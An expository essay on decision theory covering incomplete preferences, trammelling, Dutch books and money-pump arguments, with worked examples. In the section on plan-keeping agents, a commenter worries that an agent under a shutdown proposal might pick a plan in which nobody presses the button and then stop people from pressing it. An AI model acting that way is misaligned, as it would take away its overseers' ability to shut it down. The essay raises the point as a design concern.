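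Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) sets out to prove that agents with incomplete preferences can be *invulnerable*, meaning that they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable to it now. It may then pick any of these that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. When the student holds B and can have A⁻, her present preferences allow either. The second part of the rule excludes A⁻, because swapping A for B and then B for A⁻ was already worse at the start than keeping A.

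Petersen shows that an agent following this rule is invulnerable if its preferences are Suzumura consistent, which doesn't require them to be transitive. This also holds when chance affects what happens, but if the agent looks ahead and picks a plan, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that uses backward induction doesn't need this condition. These results are compatible with Gustafsson's argument because his pump assumes separability, which a rule that refers to earlier options violates.

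### Two friends and a pizza

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps can still do better by getting rid of them. They treat such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example the members are themselves, sharing a pizza. Three of the toppings have these utilities for them:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
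| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about where anchovy ranks. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Now take a simple case. Half the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. They could follow any of four plans, with these average utilities:

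| Plan | Possible results | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse both swaps | mushroom or anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| make both swaps | anchovy or pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |
| swap only for anchovy | anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| swap only for pepperoni | mushroom or pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The two committee members use their vetoes to block both swaps. If each agreed to give up one veto provided the other did too, they would make both swaps and each gain half a unit. When one situation is more common than the other, Wentworth and Lorell have them draw lots over who gives up a veto. The odds are set so that they get anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni some of the times they would have got mushroom. The committee then acts as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has an incentive to complete its preferences whenever it prefers one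 option to another and can't rank a third against either.

They offer the argument as a sketch and note that, oddly, the committee looks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. The failure to look ahead when trading seems to cause the loss. A committee that did so would compare the four plans, see that making both swaps is better for everyone than refusing both, and drop the plan of refusing. It still couldn't rank the other three plans, because any move between them that benefits John makes David worse off. Petersen's rule would let it pick any of the three, so it could have the benefit of the contract and keep its preference gaps.

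### Does the agent act as if it had no gaps?

If the committee picks the plan of making both swaps, it behaves just as it would under the contract. For this reason, some readers of Thornley's post objected that an agent that always stays consistent with its past choices acts as if its preferences were complete. They argued that decision theory describes what an agent does, whatever goes on inside it.

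A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that an agent that keeps to a plan somehow picks one of the plans open to it at the start, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. This would be a problem for the shutdown proposal, because the agent might pick a plan on which nobody presses the button and then actively stop anyone from pressing it.

Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it was free to go either way. This distinction between a predictable choice and a preference is sound, and it is enough to defend the mule's rationality. But it doesn't fully answer the commenter, who is worried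 about what the agent will do after it has set off.

We can test the claim about behaviour by giving the student the same final choice after two different histories. Let B⁺ be the law scholarship with an extra $100. She can't rank B⁺ against A⁻ either.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| She starts with | A (clarinet) | B⁺ (law plus $100) |
| She gives it up for a choice between | A⁻ and B | A⁻ and B |
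| Thornley's rule forbids | A⁻, because she turned down A | B, because she turned down B⁺ |
| She ends up with | B | A⁻ |

She faces the same two scholarships and chooses differently. No complete and transitive ranking of the scholarships could produce both histories, because it would have to place B above A⁻ and also A⁻ above B. An agent with such a ranking would give up A in the first history only if it ranked B at least as high as A, and therefore above A⁻. It would give up B⁺ in the second only if it ranked A⁻ at least as high as B⁺, and therefore above B.

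We could still find a complete ranking that fits the student's choices by counting what she turned down earlier as part of the outcome, so that "law, after turning down the clarinet" differs from "law, after turning down a better law scholarship". But any behaviour would then fit some complete ranking, as with Herb and his shares, so knowing that the student acts as if she had one would not help us predict what she will do.

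The objection is more persuasive when applied to a single history. The student has only one life, and the list of options she has turned down keeps growing. Once she has given up A for B, she will never trade B for A⁻, so in that comparison she acts as though she preferred law. Petersen calls this kind of effect *trammelling*, and the worry is that after enough choices she will have no gaps left.

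He argues that an agent that can foresee its possible choices isn't trammelled, because it settles everything when it picks its plan, and it could have picked another. For agents that meet choices they hadn't thought of, he proves limits. If the new choices bring no new options, there is no trammelling. If they do, and the options fall into groups such that the agent can compare any two in the same group and none in different groups, then it remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups. (This proof leaves out chance events.)

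The student's options fall into two groups, one for each career. However many scholarships the bursar invents, she can choose freely between the best clarinet scholarship and the best law scholarship she has come across. She loses her freedom only over the inferior versions. Petersen concludes that we should ask whether a particular agent's gaps will disappear "in a way that matters". The student's probably won't, since she has little reason to want a scholarship worth $100 less. For a machine with a shutdown button, the answer depends on which options its designers needed it to leave unranked.

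## What do Dutch books add, and what do they assume about money?

A Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, exploits an agent's degrees of belief rather than its preferences. Writers still often cite Dutch books to support conditions on preference. The Dutch book argument also relies more on money than the upfront pump does.

### Two bets on the weather

Suppose an agent is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it won't. The agent will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets.

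| Weather | Rain ticket pays | Dry ticket pays | Cost of both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | £1 | nothing | £1.20 | 20p lost |
| dry | nothing | £1 | £1.20 | 20p lost |

The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's prices, not anything about the weather. If the agent were 40 per cent confident of each result, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from it instead. He would pay 80p for the pair and collect £1, and the agent would again lose 20p. He can profit this way unless the two prices add up to £1.

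This is an instance of the Dutch book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out. An agent's *betting rate* is the price of a ticket divided by its prize. The laws of probability require that no probability is below 0 or above 1, that logical truths have probability 1, and that if two propositions can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities (*additivity*). The theorem is that if an agent's betting rates break any of these laws, some set of bets at those rates guarantees it a loss. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that if the rates obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss.

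The Dutch book theorem is about betting rates, but the argument is about degrees of belief, so it needs a premise connecting the two. De Finetti, one of the argument's founders, treated them as the same thing.

### Ramsey's remark

The other founder was Frank Ramsey, in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. Ramsey began with axioms for preferences between gambles, and derived from them a measure of value and a measure of belief that obeys the laws of probability. He then remarked that beliefs that broke those laws would also break the laws of preference, which he said included transitivity. If someone violated "these laws", his choices would depend on how his options were presented, which Ramsey called absurd, and he "could have a book made against him by a cunning better".

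Ramsey's phrase "these laws" comes directly after the laws of preference, so it more naturally refers to those, though *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) takes it to mean the laws of probability. If Ramsey did mean the laws of preference, he connected transitive preference with exploitation 29 years before the example of Mr. S. and the department head. But he didn't describe any trades, and he mentioned the betting book only in passing.

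### Three assumptions about money

Ramsey thought that offering people bets was a sound but inexact way to measure their beliefs. One source of error was "the diminishing marginal utility of money", which means that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Another was that a person may be eager or reluctant to bet "because he either enjoys or dislikes excitement". Schick identified a further assumption in 1986, that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts, and this can fail too.

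#### A pound is always worth the same

Suppose an agent has £100 and values any sum of money at its square root, so that £100 is worth 10 to it. It is 50 per cent confident of rain. It will pay at most £43.75 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. At that price it would end up with £156.25 if it rained and £56.25 if it didn't. The square roots of these sums are 12.5 and 7.5, which average 10, the same as the value of keeping its £100. It would pay the same for a ticket that pays £100 if it doesn't rain.

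A bookmaker who treated these prices as measures of belief would conclude that the agent was 43.75 per cent confident of each result. He would try to buy both tickets from it for £87.50 and collect £100. But the agent won't sell either ticket for less than £56.25, so there is no Dutch book. Its beliefs are coherent, and its buying and selling prices differ only because of how it values money.

The usual remedy is to keep the stakes small. If the ticket paid £1, the same agent would pay up to 49.94p for it and sell it for 50.06p or more, so both prices would be very close to its degree of belief. De Finetti recommended such a limit, but Ramsey had already noticed that small stakes introduce a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Rabinowicz thinks the assumption is reasonably realistic for moderate sums.

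#### A package is worth the sum of its parts

*Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) gives an example of how this can fail. A traveller has $2. The bus home costs $1, but she would rather take a cab for $6. She is willing to risk $1 to gain $6 if a die shows a six, and equally willing to make the same bet on a five. But she won't make both bets, because if she lost both she would have to walk. Together, the bets are worth less to her than the sum of their separate values.

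The agent with the weather tickets can defend itself in a similar way. It might value the rain ticket alone at 60p, the dry ticket alone at 60p, and the two together at £1. It would then refuse to pay £1.20 for the pair. Writing V for the value it gives to something, the bookmaker needs both of these equalities:

V(rain ticket) + V(dry ticket) = V(both tickets) = V(£1)

The second follows from treating equivalent things alike, since the two tickets together always pay £1. The first is the assumption that Schick questioned. Rabinowicz sees nothing illogical in rejecting it, and compares bets to cutlery. A knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and a fork are more useful than two knives. The bookmaker can exploit only an agent that decides on each bet separately, because an agent that considers the whole set at once will turn it down.

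Schick made the same criticism of the money pump, and Armendt thought it had more force there because the trades take place one after another. The criticism applies to the penny version, in which the agent pays three separate fees. But it has little force against the later upfront pump, in which the agent makes only one trade, so nobody has to add up the values of several trades.

#### Betting is neither fun nor unpleasant

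Now suppose an agent is 50 per cent confident of rain and gets 10p worth of fun from holding any ticket. It pays 60p for each of the two tickets, collects £1, and has 20p worth of fun. The bookmaker makes the same profit as in the first example, but this agent's beliefs are coherent and it has lost nothing by its own standards. The bookmaker can't charge it more for the fun than the fun is worth, because it won't pay more than 60p for a ticket.

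In a money pump, an agent's enjoyment of swapping goods could make up for the money it lost. In a Dutch book, enjoyment of betting also prevents the bookmaker from telling what the agent believes from its prices. Dislike of betting moves those prices the other way. If an agent with the same beliefs would pay 10p to avoid holding a bet, it would buy a ticket only at 40p or less and sell one only at 60p or more.

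### Betting in utility instead of money

An obvious fix is to define the bets' payoffs in utility instead of money. The payoffs then include the cab ride, the walk home and the excitement, and we no longer have to assume that a pound is always worth the same. The argument needs only an imaginary bookmaker, so it doesn't matter that a real one couldn't hand out utility.

The repair doesn't by itself show that values add up. Armendt defends additivity by asking why anyone would reject it once the payoffs include everything that matters. If the reason is that losing two stakes would trouble the agent more than twice as much as losing one, then doubling the stake on a single bet should trouble it in the same way, and its betting rate would change with the size of the stake. Armendt argues that someone who objects on these grounds has already rejected the idea of a degree of belief that stays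 the same whatever is at stake, and isn't objecting to additivity in particular.

This is a good reply when a package is worth less than its parts, but it doesn't cover packages that are worth more. Armendt mentions someone who would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow policies that together cover the same risks. He admits his reply leaves such cases open, but doubts they are common enough to ruin the argument.

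We also need a way to measure utility. Ramsey's method, in simplified form, starts with a proposition the agent treats as an even chance. If the agent is indifferent between a prize and an even chance of two others, that prize lies halfway between them in value. Repeating the comparison with other prizes produces a scale. But the method works only if the agent can rank each prize against the relevant gambles, as completeness requires. Without transitivity, the comparisons might place the same prize at two different points on the scale.

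So a Dutch book in utility can't support completeness or transitivity, because setting it up assumes both. As an argument for the laws of probability, it is less clearly circular but may be unnecessary. Theories like Ramsey's derive utilities and probabilities together from axioms about preference, so an agent that satisfies the axioms already has probabilities that obey the laws. If an agent violates the axioms, the bookmaker may have no utility scale to use.

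Armendt acknowledges that the axioms may assume additivity rather than prove it. Richard Jeffrey, who developed one of these theories, wrote of one of his own axioms, "The axiom is there because we need it". Armendt still thinks the Dutch book is useful. The axioms yield numbers that behave like probabilities, and examples of betting help give us a reason to regard those numbers as degrees of belief. That seems right, though it makes the Dutch book an aid to interpreting the axioms rather than an independent argument for them.

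### Reading the book as a symptom

The other repair is to stop treating the loss as the problem. An agent with bad betting rates may never meet a clever bookmaker, and a generous bookmaker might make it richer. If the bookmaker bought both weather tickets from the first agent at 60p each, he would pay £1.20 and collect £1, so the agent would gain 20p for certain. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". If a possible sure loss counted against the agent's beliefs, a possible sure gain would seem to count equally in their favour.

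Brian Skyrms therefore reads Ramsey's Dutch book as a dramatic illustration of an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone bets. Armendt develops this reading, using the term "divided-mind inconsistency" for giving two values to the same thing at the same time. The first agent does this by valuing a guaranteed pound at £1 when it is offered as a coin, and at £1.20 when it is offered as a rain ticket and a dry ticket. The bookmaker exploits the inconsistency by selling at the higher price and buying back at the lower.

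This answers the complaint that such bookmakers don't exist, but it still relies on the disputed assumption that a pair of tickets is worth the sum of their separate values. An agent that values each ticket at 60p gives the pair two values only if it must value the pair at £1.20. If it values the pair at £1, it has given the pair one value, and Rabinowicz argues against Skyrms that it has made no logical mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone's beliefs can break the laws of probability even if they don't give anything two values. For example, someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it. Because the theorem is a necessary truth, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by buying a bet on it from that person, who hasn't valued the same bet in two ways.

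Christensen (1996) also denies that the practical danger is what makes Dutch books important, since no clever bookmaker knows Christensen's degrees of belief and can force him to bet. In his version, beliefs *sanction* certain bets as fair, whether or not the agent would accept them. The first agent's beliefs sanction paying 60p for each weather ticket, but the two bets together can't be fair. This assumes that if beliefs sanction each bet, they also sanction the two together, so Schick's objection applies here too.

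In 2004 Christensen responded by restricting this step to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every pound equally. If a simple agent's beliefs break the laws of probability, those beliefs sanction a set of bets that together must lose money. Christensen inferred that the beliefs themselves are defective, and would be equally defective in an agent that cared about other things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a simple agent finds the bets fair only because of its beliefs and preferences together. The defect might lie in the combination, so the same beliefs might be harmless in an agent with different preferences. This objection seems sound, because Christensen's argument begins with agents that care only about money and needs a further reason to extend its conclusion to other agents. The money-pump argument avoids this step because it can use a small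 loss of anything the agent cares about.

Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes a stricter test. An agent is incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved, just as a set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation makes them all true. The weather tickets are such a set, because we can replace "it will rain" with any other claim and the agent still pays £1.20 to get £1 back. The test explains why the fault looks like a logical one, but it applies only to an agent that would accept the whole set of bets.

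### An agent with two prices

The standard argument assumes that each ticket has one price at which the agent is equally willing to buy or sell it. Hájek states this assumption explicitly and later relaxes it, and Rabinowicz says it is "not obvious" that such a price exists.

Suppose another agent will buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains for up to 40p, and will sell one for no less than 60p. It has the same two prices for a ticket on dry weather. Unlike the agent that dislikes betting, it doesn't object to bets as such. It thinks the chance of rain is between 40 and 60 per cent but can't narrow it further. It doesn't prefer the ticket to 50p, or 50p to the ticket, and changing the sum to 51p doesn't give it a preference. It has a preferential gap, so its preferences are incomplete.

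The bookmaker can't make this agent lose for certain:

- If it buys both tickets, it pays at most 80p and collects £1.
- If it sells both, it receives at least £1.20 and pays out £1.
- If it buys a ticket and sells an identical one, it gains at least 20p.

More complicated sets of bets don't help the bookmaker. If the probability of rain is one half, every ticket is worth 50p on average. The agent never pays more than 40p for a ticket or accepts less than 60p for one, so each of its bets has a positive average result, and so does any set of them. A Dutch book loses whatever the weather, so its average would be negative, and no set of the agent's bets can be one.

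So an agent can avoid every Dutch book without having complete preferences. The standard argument assumes that the agent has a single fair price for each bet, so it can't show that the agent ought to have one.

An agent can have different buying and selling prices even if its preferences are complete. The agent that valued money at its square root had two such prices, and at every price in between it had a definite preference for doing nothing. Darrell Rowbottom pointed out in 2007 that delay can have a similar effect, because a seller gets the money at once while a buyer has to wait for a possible prize. Of these agents, only the one that can't compare the ticket with the money violates completeness.

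### Passing up a sure gain

The agent with two prices might still miss a bargain. Suppose it knows that a seller will offer it the rain ticket for 45p and, immediately afterwards, the dry ticket for 45p. If it buys both, it pays 90p and collects £1, a certain gain of 10p. But it is sure to buy a ticket only at 40p or less, so it may refuse both.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a case like this to argue that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities. Each of his two bets can win $15 or lose $10, and one wins exactly when the other loses, so taking both guarantees $5. Elga thinks it would be irrational to refuse both, and argues that no acceptable rule for choosing with inexact probabilities rules out doing so. An agent with an exact probability of rain would not think both weather tickets worth less than 50p. If it thinks rain at least 50 per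 cent likely, the rain ticket is worth at least 50p to it, and otherwise the dry ticket is worth more than 50p.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with inexact probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. With the weather tickets, one way might be to compare four plans: buy both tickets, buy only the rain ticket, buy only the dry ticket, or buy neither. Buying both is 10p better than buying neither, whatever the weather, so the agent rules out buying neither. It can't rank the other three plans, and may choose any of them.

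However, an agent that has refused the rain ticket must then buy the dry one, although it could have refused the dry ticket if that had been the only offer. Its earlier refusal changes what it may do, even though the second ticket and its price are the same. Elga's supporters can object that this violates decision-tree separability, which is also Gustafsson's objection to the student's rule about scholarships. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, defends a rule that gives the right answer in Elga's case, but also constructs a more elaborate series of choices that is harder for such agents to handle.

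Even if Elga is right, his argument needs a stronger premise than the Dutch book does. An agent that refuses both tickets misses out on 10p but keeps everything it started with. Gustafsson doesn't count a missed benefit as a sign of irrationality.

### Why Dutch books don't prove every axiom

The standard Dutch book supports only the laws of probability, though Dutch books are often said to establish all the axioms of expected utility theory, and it takes much of that theory for granted. If every bet has a single price, the agent already ranks bets completely and transitively, because prices are numbers. Assuming that such a price exists also means assuming something close to continuity, that some guaranteed sum is exactly as good to the agent as a chance of the prize. Adding up the prices of separate bets assumes part of what independence requires. Armendt notes that a critic of additivity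 will also want to reject the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of independence.

The case of Mr. S. shows that a Dutch book exploits faults in degrees of belief, while a money pump exploits faults in preferences. Even if his degrees of belief obey every law of probability, so that by the converse theorem no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against him at his betting rates, he still prefers the three posts in a circle. The department head can still charge him $25 to keep the one he has.

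Some writers call any scheme that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, including money pumps, which causes some of the confusion. In that sense, there are Dutch books against several violations of expected utility theory, though even Gustafsson doesn't claim a full money pump against violations of continuity.

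## Is openness to exploitation a sign of irrationality?

Mr. S. may never meet a department head who exploits his cyclic preferences, in which case they will never cost him money. Whether he should still worry about them depends on how we read the money pump. On the *danger reading*, it shows that someone may take his money, and changing his preferences is a precaution, like locking his door. On the *fault reading*, it shows that something is wrong with his preferences, whether or not anyone ever makes him an offer.

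### The pump as a warning

It makes sense to avoid a danger only if avoiding it is less harmful than the danger itself. MacIver (2016), in *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, doubts that avoiding money pumps meets this condition, and compares the argument to never going outside because someone might attack you. Most people who ask us what we want are neutral or trying to help. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, thought the same about Dutch books: "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around".

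Making one's preferences transitive also takes effort. Someone with a thousand options has 499,500 pairs to compare, and MacIver thinks that keeping all the answers consistent could require nearly complete knowledge and an impractical amount of calculation. Mr. S. has only three posts to rank, but even he may not find the effort worthwhile. If he has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever paying the $25, his expected loss is two and a half cents, and an hour spent rethinking his career may be worth more to him than that. MacIver does advise people who play the investment markets to remove their intransitive preferences as they notice them.

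An agent could also keep its preferences and stop trading once it notices that it is being exploited. This limits its losses in the penny version of the pump, but not in the upfront pump, where Mr. S. makes his only payment before he has any losses to notice.

MacIver also points out that people are often reluctant to give up what they have. Mr. S. might choose the assistant professorship over the full professorship if he had neither, yet refuse to swap one for the other. He would then refuse the last offer in the upfront pump and would have no reason to pay. This is a good defence, but only because giving up a post matters to him and so belongs in the outcome. Once we include it, his preferences may contain no cycle.

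On the danger reading, too many preferences would also count as irrational. In *Advice for the Steady*, a thesis on decision theory, Thoma (2017) imagines an evil demon who punishes people for their preferences. The victims would do better with other preferences, but that doesn't mean there is anything wrong with the ones they have.

### Any possible situation

Gustafsson needs exploitability to show a fault in the agent's preferences. He gets this from his Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, which holds that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation. Losing money is not enough to make preferences irrational under this principle, so it doesn't apply to the demon's victims, who lose out without choosing irrationally. It does apply to Mr. S., because his preferences would make him knowingly pay for what he could have kept for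 free.

We judge beliefs similarly. Someone who believes two contradictory things about the height of a mountain has made a mistake, even if nobody ever asks about the mountain. Lewis, like Skyrms, read Dutch books this way.

Still, a payment isn't always evidence of a fault in the attitudes we are examining. Rabinowicz compares cyclic preferences with violations of *Reflection*, the principle that your present degrees of belief should match those you expect to have later, and questions whether exploitability must prove irrationality. Suppose a woman is 50 per cent confident that she could walk along a wall after three glasses of wine, but knows that after drinking them she will be 90 per cent confident. Before she drinks, a bookmaker offers to leave her alone for 10p. Otherwise he will later offer to sell her a ticket for 90p that pays £1 if she manages the walk. She foresees that she would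 buy the ticket, which she now thinks is worth 50p, so she pays the 10p. She could have kept the 10p by refusing both offers, but her beliefs when she pays seem sensible. Gustafsson avoids such cases by holding the agent's preferences fixed throughout the pump.

#### When the trader knows more

The argument requires an agent that knows as much as the trader, because a better-informed trader can exploit an agent with good preferences. Suppose a woman has an umbrella on a clear morning, and a trader who has seen the forecast offers her a sunhat for it. She accepts. At noon it rains, and she pays him £1 to swap back. She would have kept the umbrella if she had known it would rain, so the trader exploited her ignorance rather than her preferences.

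*Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* describes the exploiter in such arguments as a clever bookie "who doesn't know more than the agent himself". But real swindlers usually do know more than their victims, so this condition excludes most of the exploitation that people have reason to fear.

#### When the situation could not arise

Gustafsson's principle applies to unlikely situations but not impossible ones. If no one could offer Maurice a choice between two outcomes, as with some of his imagined holidays, a pump that requires that choice is no evidence about his preferences.

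The agent must also be able to refuse the offers. Gustafsson counts a plan as available only if the agent could follow it intentionally. If Mr. S. could not turn down a higher salary, he could not have kept his professorship for free by refusing every offer, and paying $25 to keep it would not violate the Principle of Unexploitability. This inability wouldn't defend his preferences against the charge of irrationality, because he could have the same preferences without it. That defense would work only for an agent that could not refuse such an offer in any possible situation.

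### Offers without end

The principle would wrongly imply that faultless preferences are irrational if some possible situation also forced an agent with such preferences to pay for nothing. Some critics think an endless series of offers does this, even to an agent that maximises expected utility.

Suppose an agent has A and always prefers more money to less. A trader offers it a penny, then another, and so on without end, with each offer taking half as long as the one before so that the whole series finishes in a finite time. The agent can stop at any point and keep the pennies it has. Each trade looks like an improvement, but if the agent accepts every offer, it must give back all the pennies and pay one of its own, which leaves it with A⁻, the A it started with minus a penny.

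Gustafsson replies with a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that rationality requires the agent to accept every offer.
2. At the first offer, the agent then foresees that it would accept all the others. Accepting leads to A⁻, and declining leaves it with A.
3. It prefers A, so accepting the first offer is irrational. This contradicts the supposition.

So the agent's preferences don't force it to pay. Gustafsson uses the rule of *preventative backward induction* to show that the agent can't rationally accept every offer. Under this rule, an option is irrational if rational later choices could lead to an outcome worse than every outcome they could lead to under the alternative. If the agent could rationally accept every offer, the first trade could lead to A⁻, which is worse than keeping A, so the rule forbids that trade.

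But this rule cannot give the agent a permitted choice at every offer. Suppose it did. The rule forbids accepting for ever, so an agent that continues must eventually stop with more money than it has now. Stopping now is therefore worse than anything continuing could rationally lead to, so the rule forbids stopping now. The same reasoning applies at every offer, so the agent may neither stop at any offer nor continue for ever. At some point it must therefore have no permitted choice, and by Gustafsson's own principle, its preference for more money would be irrational.

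He therefore can't apply this rule to endless series without some restriction. He also sketches another approach, in which the agent rejects any reason for a choice that it would not still find compelling later. A reason to take one more penny applies equally at every offer, and stopping after exactly seventeen pennies would be arbitrary. That leaves the agent to walk away with A, missing a sure gain but paying nothing. Gustafsson's first proof shows that the agent doesn't have to pay, but it is much less clear what the agent should do instead. A defender could also reply that the principle covers only possible situations, and that no one could complete an endless series of trades.

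### Removing the exposure and keeping the preferences

An agent may be able to stop others exploiting it without becoming any more rational. Mr. S. could see what the department head is doing and refuse to trade, but he would still have the same three preferences, and if they were irrational before, they would still be irrational. Levy concludes that we can't learn from a money pump what is wrong with them.

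In 2013 Gustafsson tried to show the fault in Mr. S.'s preferences without relying on exploitation. In his one-moment version of the pump, Mr. S. makes a single choice from all three posts, with no fees and no later offers. On this view, which Levy describes and then criticises, Mr. S.'s openness to exploitation is only a symptom of his inability to make a choice that satisfies him.

Levy replies that Mr. S. can avoid this problem too. His preferences between pairs of posts don't settle what he prefers when all three are on offer. He might pick one at random, or having a third option might change how he sees the other two. Maurice, for example, can happily choose Rome when he could also stay at home or go mountaineering, because choosing Rome seems cultured rather than cowardly.

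A defender of the argument can say that Maurice's preferences aren't really cyclic, because cowardice is part of the outcome. Levy therefore considers an agent that doesn't care whether it gets C instead of A or C instead of B. Its preferences between pairs really are cyclic. But when all three options are available, it may see C differently and choose A without preferring either of the others. It is then satisfied with its choice, even though its preferences between pairs are still cyclic.

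The one-moment version therefore needs a further premise, which Levy identifies as the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. This axiom says that if you ever choose one thing over another, you never choose the second when the first is available. Levy rejects it as an account of preference. But his agent is peculiar, because it doesn't mind which of A and B it turns down, yet minds turning down both. Without some explanation, this looks like one of the distinctions that Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about.

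Levy's reply is also weaker against the upfront pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published six years later. In that pump, Mr. S. never has to compare three posts at once, so his preferences between pairs are enough to make him pay.

### Does Mr. S. fail by his own aims?

If exploitation is only a symptom, we still need to know what the fault is. One answer is that Mr. S. pursues his own aims badly. Thoma argues that whether he does depends on what we count as his aims.

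Decision theorists usually judge an agent by its preferences between whole outcomes. Mr. S. ranks the outcomes of the upfront pump as follows:

| Outcome | Preferred to | Less preferred than |
|---|---|---|
| A: full professor | A⁻, B | C |
| A⁻: full professor, less $25 | B | A, C |
| B: associate professor | C | A, A⁻ |
| C: assistant professor | A, A⁻ | B |

He prefers A⁻ to one other outcome and likes it less than two, and the same is true of B. Thoma discusses a choice of flats with the same structure and argues that no rule based only on preferences between outcomes could allow an option like B but forbid A⁻. Yet paying $25 for nothing seems irrational, while becoming an associate professor does not.

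This goes too far, because the rule behind Ahmed's self-regulation does distinguish them. Mr. S. prefers A to A⁻ and to everything that he prefers A⁻ to. There is no outcome that he prefers both to B and to everything that he prefers B to. But the rule would also exclude a fourth post that ranked in the same place as A⁻ in his preferences, even if it was better than A in some respects. So the rule gives the right answer without explaining what is wrong with paying for nothing.

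Thoma also rejects the older complaint that Mr. S. is irrational because, whichever post he chooses, he prefers another. If your preferences are transitive and complete, choosing an option to which you prefer no other is a good way to satisfy them. But we can't assume that this is the right standard for someone whose preferences make it impossible to meet, since another rule may serve him better.

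Her own proposal is to judge agents by their desires for simpler things, such as rank, salary and leisure. Preferences between whole outcomes result from weighing these desires, and may represent them badly. By this standard, Mr. S. clearly goes wrong when he pays to stay where he is. The fee is essential to the argument because it leaves him with less money and no more of anything else he wants.

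An agent can also fail by its own aims when nobody charges it anything. Thoma discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man wearing a device with 1,000 settings, from no pain to excruciating pain. He gets $10,000 each time he goes up a setting, and can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. He prefers each setting to the one below, but he also prefers the lowest setting to the highest. If he keeps going up, he ends up in agony with almost $10 million, and has clearly done badly by his own desires.

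But a needless loss doesn't necessarily make someone irrational. In an example from Broome that Thoma considers, Abraham can't rank obeying God against saving his son Isaac. He sets out to sacrifice Isaac, then turns back halfway. He could have saved Isaac without damaging the boy's trust, but each of his choices seems permissible when he makes it. Thoma replies that we may be lenient only because the loss is small and happens once. If Abraham kept going up and down the mountain, he would seem more clearly irrational.

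Even if Mr. S. fails by his own aims when he is pumped, he could avoid this without permanently giving up his cyclic preferences. He could act against one preference at the right moment, or change his preferences temporarily. Thoma sees nothing irrational in either solution if Mr. S.'s desires are the real standard and support more than one ranking of the posts. She concludes that the argument supports acyclic preferences only for agents who want their choice dispositions to stay stable over time and across situations. Gustafsson rejects both solutions for the reasons he gives against resolute choice.

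### Running the pump on people

How people behave when someone tries to exploit them does matter for the danger reading. Economists have studied this behavior using *preference reversals*, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down.

Suppose a subject prefers a safer bet, which will probably win a small prize, to a long shot at a large prize, but values the long shot at £6 and the safer bet at £4. A trader can sell her the long shot for £5.50, give her the safer bet in exchange for it, and then buy the safer bet from her for £4.50. She is left with neither bet and has lost £1. Her preferences form a cycle that includes a sum of money: she prefers the long shot to £5, £5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot.

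Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, traded against subjects with reversing preferences until the subjects stopped trading. People don't keep losing money to such a pump forever, which supports MacIver's view that they can protect themselves. But subjects may stop because they have changed their preferences, or because they have kept them but no longer trust the trader. Gustafsson would count only a change of preferences as support for his argument.

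### What a trader could take from shoppers

Shoppers' records make it possible to estimate the danger without exploiting anyone. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how much money someone could extract from a consumer whose purchases violate the axioms of revealed preference. They call this the *money pump index*. A simple example shows how a trader could make money from inconsistent purchases:

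| | Price of apples | Price of pears | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 a kilo | £2 a kilo | 1 kilo of apples, 4 of pears | £9 | £6 |
| Week 2 | £2 a kilo | £1 a kilo | 4 kilos of apples, 1 of pears | £9 | £6 |

Each week the shopper could have bought the other basket for less, so her choices seem to show that she prefers each basket to the other. A trader could buy each basket in the week it costs £6 and sell it to her in the week she pays £9. He would make £6 on the two sales, a third of what she spent.

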